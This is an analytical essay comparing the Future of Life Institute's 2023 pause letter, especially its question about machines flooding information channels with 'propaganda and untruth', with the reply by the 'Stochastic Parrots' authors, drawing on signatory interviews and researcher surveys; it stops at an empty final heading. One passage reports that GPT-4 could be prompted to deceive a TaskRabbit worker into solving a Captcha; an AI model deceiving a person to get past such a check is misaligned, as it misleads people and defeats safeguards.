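# The "propaganda and untruth" question in the 2023 AI pause letter and the reply by the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

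## The open letter of March 2023 and the reply to it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The first of four questions that FLI and its co-signatories asked, here called the propaganda question, was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" Three days after the letter became public, four researchers whose paper it cited published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that synthetic media (machine-produced text, images, audio or video) already endangered the "information ecosystem", the sources and habits through which people learn what is true. They argued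 that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from such harms.

The two sides' views on misinformation overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) counts misinformation among the harms that AI systems of any capacity create. The reply endorsed one of the letter's remedies, marking machine-made content so that people can recognise it. The two sides could still disagree about where false content comes from, how much it should count beside other dangers, and whom the law should hold to account. Evidence can settle some of this, such as whether machine-made text changes people's minds. It is much less able to settle whether to worry more about forged videos this year or an uncontrollable machine in twenty years' time.

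### The two institutes and the four authors

FLI was founded in 2014. In *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Vice quoted FLI's mission to "reduce global catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies" and reported that Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was its president at the time of the letter. FLI's staff drafted the text and consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. That includes Musk, if Tegmark was right when he told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that Musk had no role in the drafting.

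Timnit Gebru announced DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she presented it as an independent institute that would counter large technology companies' influence over AI research. DAIR's members state as their founding belief that AI "is not inevitable, its harms are preventable", and that it can do good when people with diverse perspectives help build and deploy it.

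Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in algorithms. She led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, also a computer scientist. By 2023 Mitchell was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Emily M. Bender is a linguist who directs the computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. Angelina McMillan-Major is the least visible of the four in the coverage of the dispute. Reuters and Vice between them quoted the other three but not her.

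The four wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2020 and published it in March 2021. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot is their image for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what the words mean. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She refused to do either without further discussion, and in December 2020 the company told her that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her. Mitchell is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and FLI's footnote cites "Shmitchell, S."

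FLI attached that footnote to the claim that extensive research shows AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Stochastic Parrots comes first among the twelve works cited because they are listed alphabetically by author. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a work meant claiming its authors' support only for that sentence, not for the rest of the letter. Bender did not support even that sentence, and wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by Vice, that the risks in the paper "have never been about 'too powerful AI'".

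### The order of events

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Guzman (2023) reported the release on 14 March in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. The company claimed a large improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

FLI dated its letter 22 March, eight days after Guzman's report, and still counts from that day. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked the first anniversary on 22 March 2024. The reply, however, dates publication to Tuesday 28 March, and Vice also reported a Tuesday release. A press embargo, under which people receive a text early and agree not to release it until a set time, probably explains the gap. FLI acknowledged that somebody shared the letter on social media too soon. 28 March is therefore the safer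 date for when the public could read it.

The leak caused problems with the list of signatories. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that before the embargo ended, Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were at the top of the list, so Altman appeared to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name was back on the list, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice found fake signatures for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up.

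On Wednesday 29 March, Reuters reported that the letter had more than 1,000 signers (*Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, 2023). Bengio defended the six-month pause at a press conference the same day.

The reply from DAIR and FLI's own list of questions and answers both appeared on Friday 31 March. FLI's staff addressed two objections also made in the reply, that the letter feeds AI hype (the critics' term for inflated claims about what AI systems can do) and that it neglects present harms. The dates don't support reading either text as an answer to the other. Neither mentions the other, Bender and Gebru had already made their objections on Twitter that week, and FLI described its page as a live document that it would keep updating.

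Early counts of signatures vary, probably because the organisers had stopped displaying new names. Reuters gave a count of more than 1,800 for that same Friday, and DAIR gave more than 2,000. FLI's later figures are firmer. A PDF it produced on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, and its current page for the letter shows 31,810, as of August 2026. If the two counts are comparable, about seven in eight of the names arrived within six weeks of the letter becoming public. Vice's figure of more than 30,000 doesn't fit an article from the first week. It may be a later edit, or a count of names that FLI had not yet checked.

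### What a language model does

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Given the text $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$, it computes $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ for each candidate $w_t$. To write, the model picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Engineers train the model by feeding it many documents and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

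This procedure does not check sentences against the world. For example, the correct continuation of "The capital of Australia is" is "Canberra", but many people believe the capital is Sydney and some of them write that, so a model trained on their text will give "Sydney" some probability too. The program will occasionally pick it, and the false sentence will read as smoothly as the true one. OpenAI said that GPT-4's training data included both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, and both self-contradictory and consistent statements.

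Companies therefore add a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and engineers adjust it towards the answers people prefer. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers are statistically appealing, such as popular sayings. Before the second stage GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it did much better. The first-stage model had also been well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer generally matched the chance of the answer being right, but the second stage weakened that match. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong" and that it "hallucinates" facts, as the field calls fluent invention.

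### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

A model can thus produce falsehoods that nobody intended, and people can also use it to produce them deliberately. The field has different terms for the two cases.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. It is disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive. Some of the signatures on the letter were fake, including Altman's. Whoever entered his name to fool readers was spreading disinformation, and a reader who believed it and then told a colleague that Altman wanted to halt OpenAI's work was spreading misinformation.

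Propaganda, in a more neutral sense than the everyday one, is content that people spread to sway opinion in favour of a cause, whether or not it is true. If campaigners trying to save a library put up posters giving the correct number of children who use it, the posters are propaganda in this sense, even though they mislead no one.

The distinction between error and deceit matters in practice for language models. If a chatbot tells a voter the wrong closing time for the polls, nobody intended to deceive, and a more accurate chatbot would solve the problem. Greater accuracy would not help when a campaigner has a chatbot write ten thousand versions of the same lie, because he asked for a false statement. A pause in training, a label on machine-made text, and a law that holds companies responsible for their products' output would each affect these two cases differently.

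### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Other disasters, however terrible, leave some chance of recovery. A flood of false content would normally count as a serious harm from which a society might recover. Some researchers argue that it could still make an existential catastrophe more likely, and they call anything that does so an existential risk factor.

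Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority of the present. Suppose a coastal town can afford either a new school roof or a sea wall that will matter only in a hundred years. A longtermist will often choose the wall, because so many generations may live behind it. Someone who expects the sea to break in next winter would also want the wall, to protect herself and her neighbours. Similarly, a person can fear extinction from AI without being a longtermist, simply because he expects it within his lifetime.

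The distinction is easy to lose in this dispute because critics introduced the word "longtermism". It appears in neither the letter nor FLI's questions and answers. DAIR called FLI a "longtermist organization" and longtermism "a dangerous ideology", and Vice called longtermism "a kind of secular religion". These are judgments of longtermism, and someone could sign the letter without holding that view.

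Researchers on present harms and researchers on existential risk were already at odds when the letter came out. The first group thought talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI systems were already hurting, while the second thought an irreversible loss was too grave to leave until it was near. In a post quoted by Vice, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the long-term concerns valid but complained that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them "to divert attention from present harms".

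## What the letter says about propaganda and untruth, and what its signatories meant

The propaganda question was the first of four in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter. The others were whether to automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. Machines could already produce propaganda in March 2023, but the loss of control might never happen. The implied answer to all four questions is no, and FLI added that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

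The sentence is a question, so it commits FLI to very little. FLI didn't estimate how much false content machines would produce, by when, or how many people would believe it, so nobody can check the sentence against events as they could a forecast. FLI came closest to a forecast later in the letter, where it asked for institutions to cope with the political disruption, "especially to democracy", that it said AI would cause.

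Reuters reported the question as a warning that people could use generative AI tools to flood the internet with propaganda and untruth. That captures the tone but changes who does the flooding, since in FLI's sentence machines flood the channels and "we" let them. Reuters' wording was the better description of language models at the time because FLI's leaves out the people who prompted the models and distributed their text. In March 2023, a model wrote nothing until a person or another program prompted it, and its text reached nobody unless someone posted it or built a product that displayed it.

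The phrase "propaganda and untruth" also joins two things that can occur separately, since propaganda may be accurate and a chatbot's error may promote no cause. They are alike only in that a machine can write both and both reach readers through the same channels. The word "flood" adds a worry about volume, which would apply even if no single item were very convincing. FLI didn't say which of these it feared most.

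### What the footnotes support

The propaganda question has no footnote. The nearest one is in the introduction to the four questions, where FLI claimed that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. It used both as evidence of what the model can do, not as evidence that people will use it to mislead the public or that they would succeed.

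Several of the twelve works in the first footnote discuss false content, but FLI cited them for the letter's opening sentence, on systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Tegmark told Reuters that citing a work means claiming its support for one sentence only. By that rule, the letter does not claim that any of the twelve supports the propaganda question.

Tegmark's rule is reasonable, and most academics would accept it, but it doesn't settle every complaint. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who co-wrote one of the twelve works, objected to its appearance in the letter. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen the dangers she studies. She could hold that view and still accept FLI's sentence, since strong systems may pose the same risks as weak ones. She rejected the sentence's emphasis, which would lead a reader to think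 that the research was about systems approaching human ability, when her argument was about the AI that people already use.

FLI's second footnote is the most relevant to false content. It supports the claim that top AI laboratories acknowledge the profound risks, and it cites two press articles, one about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the other an ABC News interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) contains the text of the Altman interview. Before mentioning cyberattacks, he said, "I'm particularly worried that these models could be used for large-scale disinformation." So part of FLI's evidence that the laboratories acknowledge the risks is about disinformation, although FLI didn't attach it to the sentence about propaganda and untruth.

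The same interview does not support FLI's more dramatic questions. According to Good Morning America, Altman did not share the fear of AI models that make their own decisions and plot to dominate the world. He called the technology a tool under human control that waits for someone to give it an input. He feared which humans would be in control, especially developers who would not set the safety limits that OpenAI had set.

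Altman also discussed propaganda and untruth separately, whereas FLI joined them with an "and". He described disinformation as a use that other people might make of the models. Later, he brought up hallucinations and told users not to rely on the model as a primary source of accurate information. Good Morning America reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give accurate information.

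Altman's remark gives FLI only limited support. He said he was "particularly worried", but when the conversation turned to jobs, he said the speed of change there was the part he worried about most. He also wanted roughly the opposite of the pause FLI's letter requested, even though he shared the fear in its first question. He argued that the public should use each version while the stakes were low, because developing models in secret and then releasing something like a "GPT-7" all at once would be much more dangerous.

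### How well the pause fits the worry

In its answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause in training would not ban the use of systems already on the market, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". Anyone who wanted to fill a forum with invented news in April 2023 could therefore still have used GPT-4 or any weaker model throughout the six-month pause.

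A pause could have held back only the additional false content that a stronger model would make possible. That might be a lot, if stronger models write more convincing lies or run whole campaigns with less human help. But a pause could also have made accidental untruths more common. If OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 is right, the newer model made fewer errors than the older one, so an earlier pause would have left people with the less accurate chatbot for longer.

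FLI's reply to the charge that it neglected present harms makes the mismatch clearer. FLI listed misinformation among the harms it attributed to AI systems "of any capacity", along with discrimination and bias, concentration of economic power, damage to labour, weaponization and environmental degradation. It called these harms deeply concerning and named policies it had supported, such as the European Union's AI Act and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But it also suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation used to train a system. If systems of any capacity spread misinformation, a threshold based on computation cannot single out the ones that do.

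FLI's staff published FLI's answers after critics had spent several days saying that the letter ignored present harms. The answers are good evidence of what FLI was prepared to affirm by then, but weaker evidence of what its staff had in mind when they drafted the question.

The answers separate the two halves of the phrase better than the letter does. FLI wrote that malicious actors can use AI systems to do bad things, and that ordinary consumers "might be misled, or worse, by their output". It also gave an example that comes close to a machine deceiving someone. OpenAI had documented that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a Captcha, a test that websites use to block programs. Even in this example, people did the prompting and the lie reached only one worker, while the letter asks about machines flooding information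 channels.

The provisions that bear more directly on false content come after the letter's call for a pause. FLI wanted research and development to focus on making "today's" systems more accurate and trustworthy, among other things, so this request did cover models already in use. It also asked developers and policymakers to speed up work on governance. The measures it listed included provenance (a record of where content came from) and watermarking (a detectable signal in machine-made content), liability for harm that AI causes, auditing and certification, new regulators, and institutions to deal with disruptions to democracy.

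These measures do different things for a chatbot that errs and for a person who lies on purpose:

| Measure in the letter | A chatbot invents facts | A campaigner orders lies from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training beyond GPT-4 | Existing chatbots keep making errors; newer and perhaps more accurate ones arrive later | He keeps every existing model but waits longer for a better one |
| More accurate systems | Fewer errors | Little effect, since the chatbot is doing what he asked |
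| Provenance and watermarking | Little effect on the user, who knows that a machine wrote the answer | Readers may find out that a machine wrote his posts, if his tool marks them and he can't remove the mark |
| Liability for harm | The company has a reason to prevent errors | The effect depends on whether the law reaches him, the company or both |

FLI called for provenance and watermarking systems "to help distinguish real from synthetic" and to track model leaks. These systems would mark machine-written text whether or not it was true, and would leave lies written by people unmarked. They therefore fit a worry about machines posing as people better than a worry about untruth. FLI also asked for "well-resourced" institutions to deal with disruptions to democracy, but didn't specify what those institutions would do.

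FLI also conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a six-month pause would have ended before most of the measures against false content were in place. FLI argued that the letter and the pause could help create the political will for them. That argument is about publicity, and it would hold even if no laboratory paused. Many signatories seem to have thought similarly.

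### What the signatories told two students

FLI said that its answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, and that not all of them fully agreed with it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked signatories for their views in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 people in person or remotely, mostly in late April and early May 2023. Those without time for an interview could fill in a form.

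The study was an informal course project and was not peer-reviewed. The students described their sample as exceptionally small and openly biased, and about a quarter of the people they wrote to took part. All the interviewees read and approved the way the students presented them, which guards against misquotation but may have softened some remarks. By late April, the signatories had had a month to hear the complaint that the letter was about science fiction, so some may have stressed present dangers more than they would have when they signed.

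With those reservations, Struckman and Kupiec reported that almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. The students took those words from one anonymous respondent and did not say how many people made up the majority. The individual statements are firmer evidence. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

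The signatories wanted to get attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted regulators to act or the public to take notice. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had weighed it as a whole. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signatory agreed with any particular sentence, including the propaganda question. To find out whether false content worried the signatories, one has to look at what they said about it.

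Several signatories named misinformation without being asked about it directly. None of the statements that people rated on the students' forms mentions it, and the longer form asked the open question "What makes you nervous about AI?" Struckman and Kupiec report that multiple signatories considered AI-driven misinformation one of the field's most relevant and urgent risks, but they don't say how many. Their list groups concerns by topic and doesn't rank them by votes.

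The signatories also had different mechanisms in mind. Andrew Barto, a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, worried about propagandists who would use AI to manipulate politics. Vardi was thinking mainly of the programs that choose what people see online. He said these have always selected whatever makes the most profit, and that people "now see different realities" as a result. This can happen without anyone writing anything false, and it was well under way before GPT-4. The students added that machine-written content could make it worse.

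Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, described a third route. The way a company trains a model may make it lean towards one political side, and people who follow its recommendations may come to lean the same way. The slant can then reach the public without any campaigner, and perhaps without the company intending it. Perilli's account is the closest in the interviews to FLI's picture of machines that produce propaganda themselves.

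Other signatories worried more that people would no longer know what to believe than that they would believe falsehoods. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, feared a point at which "no-one can believe anything that is not said face-to-face". People would then doubt true statements as well as false ones. To explain how this could happen, Barto said that people rely on a respectable journalist partly because the journalist will retract a mistake, and he asked how anyone could build something like that into a chatbot. Rosman thought that democracies "can't handle that load of abuse".

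These worries go well beyond the letter's wording, and the pause it requested would not address some of them. Vardi expected AI to make phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) both more common and better. Because anyone could pay for access to GPT-4, he said, "that horse has already left the stable". Pausing the training of the next model would not remove that access. Rosman didn't think the public needed access to the largest models at all, and limiting it would have gone further than the pause. He also worried about criminals who clone a voice from a short recording and then demand a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened.

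Concerns about misinformation and about machines beyond human control overlapped among the signatories. Barto also warned, in the same set of interviews, that a system may optimise the goal it was given and produce a result that nobody wanted, a standard argument in the literature on existential risk. Rosman spoke of both fraud and toxic agents that could kill large numbers of people. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, put existential risk first and thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. But he too described the letter as an attempt to unite as many people as possible around some common ground.

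The students heard mostly from academics and engineers, but some of the more famous signatories had business interests. Musk was the chief executive of Twitter when he signed, and Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that his signature was "pretty rich". She pointed to reports by the civil society group Common Cause and others that misinformation on Twitter had risen after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge new fees for access to its research data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work on false content. Neither Musk nor Twitter responded immediately to Reuters.

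Musk's conduct has no bearing on whether the right answer to FLI's question is no. But Dori-Hacohen's complaint raises a point that the question leaves out, which is that the owner of an information channel has a large say in what it carries, whoever or whatever wrote it. FLI's sample of prominent names also includes Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left that generator in use. But the sample also includes Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology and Jeff Orlowski-Yang, the director of *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. They probably signed in good part because of the state of the information channels.

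### What AI researchers in general think

Surveys reach researchers who never signed the letter. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. It was published in a journal two years later. The team asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

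Grace and colleagues found that 86% of respondents thought AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the highest share for any scenario. The second highest, 79%, was for AI systems that manipulate public opinion on a large scale. The two scenarios correspond fairly well to FLI's "untruth" and "propaganda". Grace and colleagues caution that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data don't distinguish between these reasons. Someone could therefore rate false information above an AI catastrophe simply because it seemed nearly certain to happen.

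AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the figure was 83% for false information and 77% for manipulation of opinion, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. The declines since 2023 are small enough that a different mix of respondents might explain them. Only about 10% of invited researchers responded, and AI Impacts thinks employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

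Such widespread concern did not amount to support for slowing down. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions in similar proportions, at least half of the researchers who worried about false information must have preferred the current pace or a faster one, so Altman's combination of views was common.

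Many respondents were also concerned about extinction. In the 2023 round, between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, called such vague scenarios a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent present problems. DAIR made much the same complaint about the letter. Katja Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers saw existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Even with these questions in the survey, respondents rated false information as the greater concern.

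The figures of 83% and 86% are high largely because of the format. A respondent who rates eleven scenarios one by one can call all of them extremely concerning. The share drops sharply when respondents have to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see the group's results in between. Each of its 272 experts picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralization of power (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). "Loss of consensus reality", which is close to what Vardi and Edwards feared, had 21.6%. Since an expert could pick both disinformation and loss of consensus reality, the share that picked at least one of them is between 22% and 44%.

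The share is even lower when people name their concerns unprompted. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted researchers' open answers by theme and put misinformation at 8.8%, a little above the impact on jobs at 7.1%. Misuse by people with bad intentions was a separate theme, which may include some answers about propaganda. In what appears to be the same survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. So false content is rarely the first concern AI researchers raise, but they raise it more often than extinction. When asked about it directly, more than four in five agree that it deserves serious concern.

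## What the reply accepts and what it rejects

In their reply, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell quoted about ten phrases from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter, but not the propaganda question. One phrase comes from the sentence directly after the letter's four questions, which says that "such decisions" must not go to unelected tech leaders. In the text that DAIR published, they agreed with that sentence. "Such decisions" are the ones in the four questions, so they accepted that technology executives should not decide whether machines may flood the information channels with propaganda and untruth. They added that academics enjoying an "AI summer", a period of enthusiasm and generous funding, shouldn't decide either, because most of them depend on Silicon Valley for money. FLI had ended its letter by hoping for a long AI summer.

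The four acknowledged the harm in two other places. They endorsed FLI's call for provenance and watermarking systems, and said they had proposed the same thing in Stochastic Parrots. They also named an "explosion of synthetic media" that "endangers our information ecosystem" as the second of three harms that AI systems were already causing. The first was the exploitation of workers and the "massive data theft" behind the products, and the third was the concentration of power in a few hands.

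The words "misinformation", "disinformation", "propaganda" and "untruth" don't appear in the reply. The four wrote about synthetic media, which includes an accurate summary by a chatbot and excludes a lie that a person typed. They gave a second reason to worry about it, that it "reproduces systems of oppression", and a text can do that without containing a factual error. So synthetic media overlaps with FLI's "propaganda and untruth" but isn't the same category.

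### Bender's own thread

Bender was more explicit in a thread she posted that week, going through the letter almost line by line. She wrote that she was "glad" FLI and the signatories were asking the propaganda question, but that the questions after it were "just unhinged #AIhype" that helps companies sell their products. Reuters reported that she had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", but not that she welcomed the first question. Her co-authors did not sign the thread, and their joint reply does not welcome the question, so this counts as her view alone.

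The questions she called unhinged include the one about automating away all the jobs. This is surprising, because she takes harm to workers seriously. Later that year, she and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* about employers who lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. She was probably objecting to the assumption that machines could do all the jobs, since she denied throughout the thread that anyone had built, or was building, a "digital mind".

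FLI had written that not even the creators of these systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. Bender answered that OpenAI could control ChatGPT by not offering it to everyone as an easy source of "non-information poisoning our information ecosystem". She used "non-information" to mean text that nobody wrote to inform anyone. On this view, a flood of machine-made text results from a business decision that the company can reverse.

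FLI was talking about a different kind of control, because a company that withdraws a chatbot controls who can use it but still can't predict what the model will write for those who do. Bender's answer also wouldn't work for a model whose files other people have already copied. It does fit the propaganda question well, because that question is about what "we" let machines do, and a company that puts a chatbot on the open web is the one letting them.

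In the thread, she also accepted some of FLI's remedies. She agreed that developers should make systems more accurate, transparent and interpretable. She wanted the law to require provenance and watermarking, and thought it should always be obvious when text, images or voices are synthetic. She supported liability, but disliked FLI's phrase "AI-caused harm" because it leaves out the people who decide to deploy the systems. She wanted public research money to go first to fields outside computer science that study the effects of the technology. She rejected "aligned" as a codeword for fantasies about superhuman machines, and "loyal" because it suggests a sentient being.

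### From hype to misplaced trust

In their joint reply, the four argued that the letter does damage with descriptions such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". They argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and gives them human qualities, which "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". They thought this belief leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT uncritically and to treat those systems as responsible for what they produce, when responsibility belongs to their builders.

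Bender had been making parts of this argument before FLI published its letter. *Media*, her list of her own writings and interviews, includes a June 2022 Guardian article titled "Human-like programs abuse our empathy" and a December 2022 article in which she and Chirag Shah told readers to beware of "the human-sounding ChatGPT".

The reply doesn't explain why people see a mind behind a text. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an article for an Oxford research encyclopedia, offers an explanation from linguistics. Bender argues that readers work out what the writer must have meant by choosing those words, rather than unpack a meaning that the writer packed into the sentence, as many people think they do. To do this, readers draw on what they believe about the writer, including what the writer knows and expects them to know. Someone who finds a note at home that reads "We're out of milk"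 takes it as a request to buy some, because she imagines a flatmate who wants milk. She would read the note the same way if a program had strung the words together by probability, even though nobody wanted milk.

Bender's main historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, such as "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who had seen the rules to understand that the program was responding mechanically. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychologists talked excitedly about using it to give more people access to psychotherapy.

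ELIZA supports the claim that people see minds behind fluent text, but it weakens the claim that the letter's language is to blame. Weizenbaum hadn't told his secretary that the program was a powerful digital mind. If fluent text is enough, phrases like FLI's can at most strengthen an illusion that ChatGPT produces by itself. Bender says the chat format and the use of "I" enhance that illusion, and companies such as OpenAI chose both. The letter may still have added to the illusion, but it would take experiments to show whether this kind of hype raises trust.

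Bender develops the reply's argument about blame further in her encyclopedia article. She draws on 1996 work by Helen Nissenbaum, who gave four reasons why responsibility gets lost when organisations use software: many people have a hand in making and using a program, so no one person is clearly at fault; software licences disclaim liability; people accept bugs as normal; and the computer is the nearest thing to blame. Bender's most recent example is Diella, a chatbot for citizen services in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender replied that such decisions almost certainly require judgement, and that officials who leave them to a chatbot are shirking a duty that voters gave them.

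The same thing can happen with false content. Suppose a chatbot generates text accusing a local councillor of fraud that never took place. If her neighbours conclude that "the AI got it wrong", they are less likely to ask why a company sold a product that produces unchecked accusations. This part of the argument doesn't depend on how capable the systems are, because a very capable system can still produce a false accusation, and a company will still have chosen to sell that system.

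If the four are right, FLI made the problem in its own first question, about propaganda and untruth, somewhat worse by writing about digital minds. They never mentioned that question, but the conclusion follows from what they wrote. It applies only to some kinds of false content. A student who asks ChatGPT for the date of an event knows she is using a machine, so an inflated idea of the machine may make her less careful. But a voter who reads an invented story on a fake local news site thinks a journalist wrote it, so his beliefs about machine minds don't affect whether he is fooled. The four would help him by requiring that people always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media.

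Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, criticise sentences like "the model creates realistic video" because they present the system as acting on its own and hide the people who build and use it. The propaganda question, "Should we let machines flood our information channels", has the same fault. Yet Bender did not object to it in the 2023 thread where she objected to "AI-caused harm". The reply's phrase "explosion of synthetic media" also leaves out who caused it, although the summary at the top of the reply attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations". It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the wording of one sentence that FLI wanted to excuse companies.

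### The two texts side by side

The table compares each text's statements on false and synthetic content. Where a text has nothing specific on a point, the entry gives its closest statement.

| | The letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | "Machines", if "we" let them | The companies that build and deploy the systems |
| When | A choice still ahead; disruption to democracy that AI "will cause" | Already happening in March 2023 |
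| Why | Laboratories race to build systems that nobody can reliably control | Companies pursue profit, and hype leads people to trust the output |
| Who suffers | Everyone who shares "our" information channels; democracy | Everyone who relies on the information ecosystem, and groups that already face oppression |
| What to do | Pause training beyond GPT-4; watermarking and provenance; liability; new regulators | Label all synthetic media; disclose training data and model designs; hold companies accountable for outputs |

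The two sides are closer on the causes than the table suggests. The four also wrote about a "race towards ever larger 'AI experiments'", and Bender agreed in her thread that the race was out of control, but they differed from FLI on what drives it. FLI presented the laboratories as locked in a race, which makes an agreement among them to pause the natural answer. The four saw a series of decisions that companies make for profit, and a company that gains from each decision has little reason to keep such an agreement unless a law enforces it.

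The reply gives less attention to false content when it names the people affected than when it lists the harms. The four named several groups who should have a say in decisions about AI: immigrants subjected to "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. None of these groups is included because false content misled them as readers or voters. The four may have thought that people misled in this way needed no special mention because everyone reads. Still, FLI's first question states the problem of false content more directly than this list does.

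### Adapting to AI or refusing it

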